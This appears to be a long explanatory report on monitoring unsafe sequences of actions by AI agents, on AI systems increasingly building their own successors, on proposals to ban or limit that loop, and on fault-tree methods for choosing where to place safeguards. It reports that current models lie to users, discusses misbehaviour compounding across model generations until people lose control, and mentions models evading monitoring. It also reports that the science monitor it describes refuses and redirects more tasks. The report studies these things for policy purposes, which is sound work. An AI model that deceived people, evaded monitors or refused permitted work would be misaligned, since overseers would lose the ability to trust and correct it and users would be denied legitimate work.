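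The monitor had two advantages over the judge that weaken this result as evidence for judging sequences. It rated steps by the same rules that defined a violation, and it had access to each run's task type. Access to the task type may account for most of its success. On the full set of 357 runs, flagging every communication and data-handling run before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97 percent) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 percent). That is about as good as the monitor's performance, without using the sequence of steps. A supervisor could still use the monitor to decide when to step in, since it gives a warning on average 3.7 steps before the violation.

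False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use. More than half of the runs in this experiment ended in a violation. If only 10 in 1,000 did, a monitor with the same error rates would catch nine or ten of them but also stop about 117 safe runs. Most companies would soon turn it off or start ignoring it.

### Catching unsafe sequences in science

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the sequence matters. It studies science agents, which propose research, run scientific software and write up the results. It starts from an existing safety system whose monitor approves or blocks each tool use separately. The paper reports 80 tasks in which this monitor approved every step but another language model, GPT-4o, judged the whole sequence unsafe. These sequences were short, averaging three or four steps.

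SciTrace evaluates each proposed step together with all the earlier ones. It also carries warnings from one stage of the research to the next, so that a concern raised about the original idea is still visible when the agent plans an experiment. It flagged at least one step in 63 of the 80 tasks, or 78.8 percent. The rate was highest in biology and medicine, at 83.3 percent, and lowest in information science, at 64.3 percent. Removing the part of its scoring that deals with combinations lowered the share of safe tool uses from 92.5 to 86 percent, so looking at the history seems to have made tool use safer.

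SciTrace also had drawbacks. It refused 5.9 percentage points more of the tasks outright than the older system did, and redirected 12.2 points more to a safer alternative. Safe completions rose by 19.2 points, so it didn't achieve its results merely by refusing more. But a scientist whose project is redirected gets an answer to a somewhat different question than the one they asked. Each run also took 37 to 44 percent longer.

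Every task in the test was one that the benchmark's designers considered risky, so Swaminathan and colleagues can't say how often SciTrace would interfere with a harmless project that resembles a dangerous one. They also used older models and relied on GPT-4o to decide which sequences were unsafe. In an informal comparison with human ratings, GPT-4o did noticeably worse in physics and materials science than in biology and chemistry. Some of the 80 sequences may therefore have been harmless, and flagging those would have been a mistake.

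### Dangers nobody has named

Peiris knows that researchers are building monitors for whole sequences, but she doubts these will be enough, because somebody must first map out the ways things can go wrong. This is feasible for a robot or a self-driving car, which has a limited and known set of actions. But a capable agent can devise new sequences of actions as it works, and may go wrong in a way nobody thought to monitor. SciTrace's weakest result, in information science, fits her objection. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that it did worse there because they had designed it mainly around the dangers of the physical sciences.

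If people can name a harm and measure how close it is, they can guard against it even when they haven't foreseen the route to it. A daily spending limit works whatever the agent buys and in whatever order, because the company only has to decide how much is too much. SafetyDrift's definition of a violation likewise covers any sequence that combines sensitive data with an irreversible use of the network. The five-second pause on the Chicago exchange in 2010 didn't require anyone to know why prices were falling.

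Kurady and colleagues point out that checking whole sequences of steps is an established technique in other kinds of software. The safeguards around AI agents seldom use it, but it would be an exaggeration to say that they never do.

Peiris's argument is stronger when nobody has anticipated the harm. A monitor then has no total to watch and would find the problem only by luck, and a check on single steps would do no better. An operator could still limit how long an agent may run before a person looks at its work, without guessing what might go wrong. But it is hard to know where to set that limit. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiment, a limit of 25 steps would not have prevented any violations, because no run lasted longer than that.

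## Proposals to ban or limit AI that builds better AI

AI companies use agents to help build their next models. A better model can do more of the work on its successor, so the steps form a loop. Recursive self-improvement would mean an AI system designing and developing its successor entirely by itself. Nobody has reported a system that can do this, but members of the US Congress proposed to ban it in 2026, and a research institute had already drafted a treaty that would stop it. But almost every step in the loop is already routine, and the companies want to take all of them.

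### The loop, link by link

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* is the fullest public account of the loop. Anthropic makes and sells the Claude models, so it has a reason to describe them as capable, but it is fairly open about the weaknesses of its figures.

Models have advanced furthest in writing code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude let them produce four times as much, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

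Models run experiments too. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In that test, people set the goal. In another project, Claude agents designed every experiment themselves to study whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the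 problem and written the scoring rules.

In the same project, a model supplies training data, since the strong model has to learn from a weaker model's judgments. Training models on their own output or on other models' output is now a large field of research.

Claude also grades results. It reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are added, and the company calculates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. In another test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model the previous November. Picking moments when people had chosen badly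 favored the models. Where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

Models also help with training. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two or three days. People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

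### Why people fear the whole loop

A supervisor would have no reason to object to any of these jobs. Engineers used to do each of them, and some make AI safer. The experiment on supervising stronger models, for example, was safety research.

One fear is that AI that builds better AI could produce new models faster than anyone could test them. Suppose the first successor takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third takes about 7.7, and any number of generations would fit into 60 months. In reality something would stop this acceleration, such as a shortage of chips, but new models might outpace testing before then. If improvements instead became harder to find as fast as the models got better at finding them, every generation would take 12 months and the process would be much less frightening.

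The other fear, raised by Anthropic, is that today's rare cases of misbehaviour could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of the models. If each model checks only the next, a small change in behaviour can pass every check, as with the supplier whose price rose by 3 percent a month. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

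AI that helps build better AI can be dangerous even if people still do part of the research. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. Six months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggested that this was already happening. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing part of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range for this estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

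Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration at twice the fastest rate of progress that the company sustained before AI contributed much. The baseline is fixed because a company that compared each quarter only with the last might never notice a dramatic change. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

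### What still slows it down

The usual reply is that even when AI does most of a process, the part people still do limits how fast the whole can go. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 10 percent at their old speed, the whole process would go only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a bottleneck.

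Compute, meaning the use of computer chips, is another limit. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips however quickly the ideas come. Cotra uses a simple model to estimate how much this matters:

1. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If growth doubles while compute increases at its old rate, algorithms must be improving three times as fast.
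2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, three times the progress from the same compute takes nine times the labour.

Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates four to nine times the labour, which she then raises to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. So most of a tenfold gain in labour does not translate into faster progress. This limit has not stopped progress from doubling, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

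Some new algorithms also bring large gains only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes an invented method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers limited to small runs might discard such a method. Davidson agrees that this makes runaway improvement without more compute less likely, but thinks the effect is small.

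Human approval is a different kind of limit because a company can remove it. As long as people must approve each change, they control how quickly changes are made. But a company whose rival lets its models approve their own changes will be under pressure to do the same. It can give up human approval gradually, starting with the changes that seem least important.

### Which link each proposal would break

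In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require companies to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it. After the pause, the Act would mainly interrupt the escalation at its last step, building a successor. Models could still write code and run experiments, but an official would see the plan for the next model before the company started developing it.

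Two other proposals specifically target AI that improves itself. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Ro Khanna, another Democrat, planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026).

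A ban on AI that builds better AI would need to define when individually acceptable steps combine into the banned activity, even though it seems to avoid the problem of judging each step. If the ban covered any AI that helps to build better AI, Anthropic would have been breaking it by early 2026, as would any other company whose models wrote its training code. If it covered only AI that builds its successor without human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve each stage, perhaps without understanding it. A useful ban would have to fall between the two, and might set a maximum share of research that AI may perform or a minimum that a person must check.

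Either limit needs measurements that companies have only begun to make. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor the figures. A legislator could base a path rule on these measurements, though any limit would be fairly arbitrary. If AI writes 80 percent of the code today, a limit of 50 percent would disrupt the companies badly, and a limit of 95 percent might take effect too late.

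The most drastic proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would interrupt the escalation at several points at once. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that banned the largest training runs, tracked AI chips and restricted research. The ban might last for decades.

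The restrictions on research go furthest into ordinary work. A treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book from the same institute, lists five kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for creating the most advanced models
- ways to train models on scattered or consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for better AI chips

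The first item includes anything that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Read literally, it would cover an engineer who makes an existing chatbot cheaper to run. An international body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to only monitor, so it might let the engineer continue under supervision. Scher and colleagues also want explicit exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They dislike restricting research, but argue that a limit on training alone would fail because better algorithms would make up for smaller training runs.

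Inspectors would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the work. Enforcement becomes less feasible if agents can run a research project for $18,000 with little human help, because there are fewer people to interview and fewer who might report a violation. Scher and colleagues foresaw part of this problem in 2025, when they wrote that once AI can substantially automate its own development, authorities will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. If METR is right, AI may already have reached that point.

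A laboratory could also act alone by keeping its best model out of research on the next one. Software could enforce this step rule by checking which model each request goes to and which project it comes from. The rule could slow the loop considerably, because the newest models are much better than earlier ones at speeding up training code. But it would need a boundary between frontier research and other work, and the experiment on supervising stronger models might fall on either side. If the laboratory sold the model to its rivals, they could use it for the research that the laboratory had given up.

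Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would mostly change which company is in front. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The parties to a pause would also have to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a less demanding measure in November 2026. He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and agree not to cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss is its average error.

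Kaplan is interested in shared limits but argues that loss alone is a poor basis for them, because developers can improve a model without lowering its loss. They do this after pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might bring other safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new models.

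### Whether to ban an outcome or its precursors

The Act bans both superintelligence and the traits that might lead to it, and each part has a drafting problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

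Some campaigners would define the banned technology by its result, for example as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay by a lawyer on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a ban is useless because nobody could show a violation until the outcome had occurred, and after an extinction nobody would be left to enforce the law. The lawyer also expects companies to work as close as they can to the limit of a vague definition, as they do with tax law, particularly if the penalty is only a fine.

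The Act's definitions avoid the worst of this, because officials can test what a system can do before it does any harm. But they can do so only after someone has built it. Scher and colleagues think that is too late, since nobody can reliably predict when a model in training will become dangerous. The first definition may also be too broad. A prosecutor could argue that it covers today's models, because they already match skilled people at a wide range of tasks.

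Banning precursors is meant to stop developers earlier. According to Roll Call, the Act's "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include an AI system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Reason claims in the title of its article that the Act would criminalise today's AI.

The charge is plausible. Scher and colleagues, who want a stricter ban than Sanders does, report that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. Programmers also routinely ask agents to edit the software that controls the agents' own tools, and an agent that does this is arguably modifying its own functions. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a careful definition could exempt this kind of editing. But a ban on any model that deceives someone even once would cover almost every model,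 and limiting the ban to "serious" deception would bring back the vagueness that precursors were supposed to remove.

The lawyer proposes defining precursors by numbers. The essay cites nuclear controls, which use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The comparison is a little inexact. International inspectors use those figures as the approximate amounts that could make a bomb, and must be able to detect if that much goes missing, but the figures don't limit what a country may own. That suggests using a number to decide when to inspect, which is easier to justify than using it to decide what to forbid.

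The essay suggests precursors such as systematic deception and the ability to acquire resources, though the lawyer offers them only as illustrations. Unlike plutonium, which can be weighed, these have no agreed unit of measurement. The essay predicts that policymakers will therefore fall back on compute, which is the easiest thing to measure.

### Whether a limit on training compute still works

Laws and treaty drafts usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it performs. California's SB 53, a safety law in force since January 2026, applies to developers based on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The draft treaty is much stricter and would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

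These are step rules. They are attractive because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before starting it, so the rules can block a model before it is built. They also don't require anyone to define superintelligence or detect a loop of AI building better AI.

Kaplan's article of December 2026 undermines proposals to regulate only training runs above a compute threshold. He writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were then among the best in the world. A regulator who looked only at runs above that number would have missed these models.

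Anthropic draws the same conclusion. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

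Lowering the threshold once won't be enough. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. If AI now speeds up research, the compute needed could fall faster. A fixed threshold will therefore allow more capable models every year without anyone breaking the rule. A regulator could lower the threshold on a schedule, but would eventually be regulating university laboratories and then home computers.

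This is less of a problem for the draft treaty than it seems, because a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would escape the threshold in SB 53 but would still be ten times over the treaty's limit. The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, a measure meant to keep that limit useful for longer. But the two measures depend on each other, because secret research would make smaller runs more dangerous. Kaplan's article suggests that this research is worth more than many people had assumed.

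The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, calls Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Such plans assume that inspectors can monitor every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. Another user replies that the strongest Claude models probably took more than 10²⁶ operations, since Kaplan wrote only about most Claude models. That user guesses that matching one of the strongest would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the latest algorithms. If that is right, inspectors have more time than the opening post implies, though a third user expects secret projects to be easier and any pause to be shorter.

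### What chip controls could still do

Limits on chips don't depend entirely on the size of a single training run. The draft treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. A group of 16 would then need the following times:

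| Operations in the training run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 10²⁶ | 500 years |

A small hidden group of chips can't train anything like a current Claude model in a useful time. But after four more years of algorithmic progress at the old rate, the same chips could finish in about three weeks a training run that would take them five years now. Chip controls can delay this kind of training, but how long they delay it depends on how well the research restrictions work.

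They also affect the other links in the loop. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2.50 an hour to rent an H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $175 million, less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving customers, but the company also needs chips for experiments, reinforcement learning, and running the copies of Claude that write its code. This fits Kaplan's view that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though individual runs are smaller than people thought.

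Limiting a laboratory's total research compute would therefore slow the loop in a way that limiting single runs can't. In Cotra's simple model, cutting the compute for experiments to a ninth would cancel the benefit of nine times as much labour. The effect might be larger, because AI researchers also run on chips, so a laboratory with fewer chips would have fewer researchers. It might also be smaller, if better researchers learn to get more from each experiment. The limit is a path rule, because someone has to add up all the runs, but it would be much harder to avoid by splitting a large run into several small ones.

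Enforcing it would require knowing what the chips are doing. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would first check whether chips are running existing models, which is mostly allowed, or training new ones. That distinction worked reasonably well when models mainly answered questions. But when an agent designs an experiment or improves training code, its chips are also just running an existing model, and an inspector can't tell this from ordinary use without looking at the work itself. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on the use of models would have to be more invasive. Inspectors would need to read what the models write, including what they write for the laboratory's customers.

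## How to choose which link to break

Limits on chips, training runs and research would each break a different link in the loop in which AI builds better AI, and each would burden different people. Engineers face a similar choice when they decide where to put safeguards in a spacecraft or a nuclear power station. They have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and analysts have applied their methods to nuclear war and human extinction.

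### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a harm back to its causes. The analyst asks what immediately causes the harm, then what causes each of those causes, and stops at events that need no further explanation. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis*, Bell Labs introduced the method to analyse a ballistic missile.

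Suppose the dishonest clerk can steal from his company in two ways. In both, he first adds a false supplier to the books (A). He then either approves an invoice from it (B) or records a refund the company owes it (C). Finally, he releases the payment (D). The theft requires A and (B or C) and D.

| Links broken | Path through the invoice | Path through the refund |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Stopped | Stopped |
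| D alone | Stopped | Stopped |
| B and C together | Stopped | Stopped |
| B alone | Stopped | Open |

A cut set is a set of links that stops every known path to the harm when all of them are broken. The smallest cut sets here are A alone, D alone, and B and C together. Engineers use the term in the opposite sense. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) defines a cut set as a set of events that together cause the harm, and a path set as a set of events whose absence prevents it.

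Breaking B alone may still help. Suppose the clerk has a 10 percent chance of adding a false supplier. If he adds one, he tries the invoice 30 percent of the time and the refund 20 percent of the time, and half of his attempts end in a payment. The chance of a theft is then 2.5 percent. Blocking false invoices lowers it to 1 percent if the clerk never switches to refunds, but leaves it at 2.5 percent if he always does.

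Fault trees suit chains of acceptable steps better than their name suggests, because they have a symbol for events expected in normal operation and a gate for events that cause harm only in a particular order. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that several likely and "nearly benign" events can combine into a disaster, and that such combinations often threaten safety more than a single rare accident does.

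But a tree contains only the paths somebody has thought of. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) states that a reliable analysis must in principle describe every way of reaching the bad outcome, which nobody can do for a nuclear crisis.

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, thinks the usual methods also make analysts look for the wrong thing. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded during descent, they produced some stray signals, which was normal. The software treated these signals as a landing, as specified, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed although every part had met its requirements, so an analyst looking for parts that might fail would have missed the danger.

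A fault tree could have included the stray signals as a normal event, so the objection applies more to how analysts fill in the diagram than to the diagram itself. Leveson's remedy is useful either way. She would have engineers state a condition that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and assign responsibility for enforcing it. Like a spending limit, this works even if nobody foresaw how the harm would happen.

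### Why cost decides in a simple chain

Suppose a harm requires three events in a row. The first has a 10 percent chance of happening, the second a 20 percent chance if the first has happened, and the third a 5 percent chance if both have. The chance of the harm is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result, so a link's position in the chain makes no difference. If nothing else distinguishes the links, the best one to work on is the one whose probability is easiest to halve.

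The relative change determines how much the risk falls. Cutting the first number by five percentage points, from 10 to 5 percent, halves the risk, but cutting the second by five points, from 20 to 15 percent, reduces it by only a quarter.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) apply this arithmetic to catastrophes that might kill everyone. They divide such a catastrophe into its origin, its spread to the whole world, and a final stage in which it reaches the last survivors. They call the defences against these three stages prevention, response and resilience. If terrorists might release an engineered virus, for example, governments can combat extremism, prepare to contain an outbreak early, and build shelters where some people could survive.

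The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that the risk gets past each defence. Halving any one of these chances therefore halves the chance of extinction, but a chance close to 100 percent is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on containing the damage and would instead pay for deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. They also expect each defence to become more expensive to improve once people have made the easy improvements. A large budget should therefore usually cover all three defences, but a small budget may be best spent on a single defence.

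Which link to break also depends on how the harm grows. A nuclear war can grow in very few steps, because a few people control large arsenals. That leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step would do a lot of good. An epidemic grows through many small steps, so early detection is more valuable. The response must also survive the disaster it is meant for. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing plans for a power cut on computers.

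### Barriers that fail together

People can multiply the chances in this way only if they know how each failure affects the others. If two alarms fail independently, each 10 percent of the time, they fail together 1 percent of the time. But if they share a power supply and fail only when it does, they fail together 10 percent of the time. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn against this mistake of treating one event as two. They add that nobody can find shared causes from the diagram alone. An expert has to notice, for instance, that a part and its spare came from the same manufacturer and may have the same defect.

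Missile warning systems use satellites and radar as two seemingly independent checks for an attack, but Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that this doesn't prevent errors that arise outside both. In 1980, a false warning of incoming missiles at the American warning centre was caused by a faulty computer chip, not by either kind of sensor.

One event can also create a danger and remove the protection against it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted many planes to this one, and the congestion stopped them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. But they admit that their own calculation ignores how defences affect one another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the search for a treatment.

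Adding barriers can increase the risk. Scott Sagan gave three reasons why hiring more guards might make a nuclear site less secure: one error may defeat all the guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested these reasons in a simulation, and the results supported two of them. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. He adds that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit, which Sagan accepts.

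The arithmetic is least reliable when somebody is trying to get past the barriers. It assumes that failures are random, and Leveson objects that people and software don't fail that way. A burglar who finds the front door locked will try the windows, so a better lock on that door may not reduce burglaries. The easiest path still open to someone who plans ahead is a better guide to the danger than the product of several probabilities.

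### A model of accidental nuclear war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used a fault tree to estimate how often the United States or Russia might launch nuclear missiles because of a false alarm. In their model, a launch requires three things:

1. The warning system produces a serious false alarm, or terrorists set off a nuclear attack that looks like one by the other country.
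2. Officials treat the alarm as serious enough to brief the country's leaders.
3. The leaders decide to launch before the supposed attack arrives.

This can happen in calm times or in a crisis. A crisis adds another path, because officials may then treat a minor alarm as a serious one if they can't explain it in time. From 1977 to 1983, the American system produced between 43 and 255 minor alarms each year and at most two serious ones.

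Barrett and colleagues gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran the model 10,000 times. They also ran a version in which leaders never believe a false alarm in calm times.

| Chance of an accidental launch per year | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range containing 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

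The top of the range is 350 times the bottom in the main version and 5,000 times the bottom in the other. Given the model's inputs, crises take up about half a day a year on average but account for about half the risk. That supports precautions designed for a crisis, such as postponing missile tests.

Barrett and colleagues used the model to assess only two measures. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, or to 0.5 percent if only one country did so. The other measure, which Podvig had suggested, was for each country to take its forces off alert part of the time without revealing when to the other. If both did this half the time, the risk would fall by about half. This result adds little, because Barrett and colleagues had assumed that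 no false alarm could lead to a launch while forces were off alert.

Either measure might make a deliberate war more likely. A country could promise to keep its submarines away and then use one for a surprise attack at close range. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) says that someone should study such effects before recommending either measure. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic, warning that for many proposals, including smaller arsenals, nobody knows whether the net effect would be good or bad.

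Some of the most important inputs are little more than guesses. The *Appendix and Supplement* to the model (2013) reports no suitable case of leaders facing a high-level false alarm during a crisis, so it treats every probability of a launch from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. For calm times, it uses one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia didn't launch, and its formula gives an average of 33 percent. Podvig doubts that the 1995 alarm went as far as the famous story claims. Removing the case for that reason would raise the average for calm times to 50 percent, even though the historical record would look less alarming.

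Researchers can't use history to correct the guesses either. The model covers 37 years without an accidental war, and Barrett and colleagues calculate that this is long enough to reject only estimates above 8 percent a year. If the true risk were 2 percent a year, there would still be a 47 percent chance of going 37 years without an accidental war. The model also assumes that Russian procedures resemble American ones, but Podvig describes a Soviet plan to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

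Barrett and colleagues ask readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular figures. Two of them, Baum and Barrett, returned to the subject with De Neufville in *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (2018), but did not give a probability. The model is more useful for comparing measures than for estimating the danger. The guess about whether leaders would launch in a crisis multiplies the probability of every crisis path in the tree, so it largely cancels out when we calculate the proportion by which a measure reduces the crisis risk.

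### Counting the ordinary uses

These calculations leave out the people who use a link for good reasons. In an invented example, a large company's staff look up suppliers' records 1,000,000 times a year, change suppliers' bank details 10,000 times, and send urgent payments 200 times. There are ten frauds a year, and each uses all three links once.

| What the company bans | Ordinary uses stopped | Frauds prevented | Ordinary uses stopped per fraud prevented |
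|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up records | 999,990 | 10 | 99,999 |
| Changing bank details | 9,990 | 10 | 999 |
| Urgent payments | 190 | 10 | 19 |

Each ban prevents the same ten frauds, but a ban on urgent payments disrupts far less ordinary work. If four of the ten thieves respond to that ban by asking for a cheque instead, it prevents only six frauds while still stopping 190 ordinary payments, or about 32 for each fraud prevented.

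The company could prevent the other four frauds by banning changes to bank details instead. That would stop 9,800 more ordinary uses, or 2,450 for each additional fraud prevented, which is worthwhile only if the frauds are very large. It would probably do better to ban cheques as well as urgent payments. If staff send 300 ordinary cheques a year, the two bans together would stop 490 ordinary uses and prevent all ten frauds, or 49 uses per fraud, unless the thieves find another route. This is the same choice as between A and the pair B and C. A cut set with two links can stop fewer ordinary uses than a cut set with one if few people need either of the two links.

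The company could also check changes to bank details instead of banning them. Suppose it phones each supplier before making a change, and this catches nine of the ten frauds but wrongly blocks 5 percent of the ordinary changes. It then blocks about 500 ordinary changes, or 55 per fraud prevented, compared with 999 under a ban. A good check can make a busy link worth using, provided that the company has the resources to do the checking, which here means making 10,000 phone calls.

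### What makes a link worth breaking

Which link to break depends mainly on what share of the harmful paths pass through it and what share of its uses are ordinary. Both shares can change. For example, a fixed limit on training compute covers fewer dangerous models as algorithms improve.

Easy substitutes can count for or against a ban. Banning urgent payments achieves less if thieves can easily switch to cheques, but it also does less harm than one would expect from the 190 stopped payments if honest staff can easily wait a day for an ordinary payment. The best link to break is therefore one that the harmful chain needs and ordinary users can do without. A missile test during a crisis comes close, because the Air Force can usually test the missile a month later.

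Someone also has to be able to tell when a person uses the link and why. A captain can see a warship simulating an attack, but an exchange that sees a trader cancel an order can't see whether he intended to cancel it when he placed it. If nobody can tell harmful uses from harmless ones, the only choices are to stop everyone from using the link or to look for another link to break.

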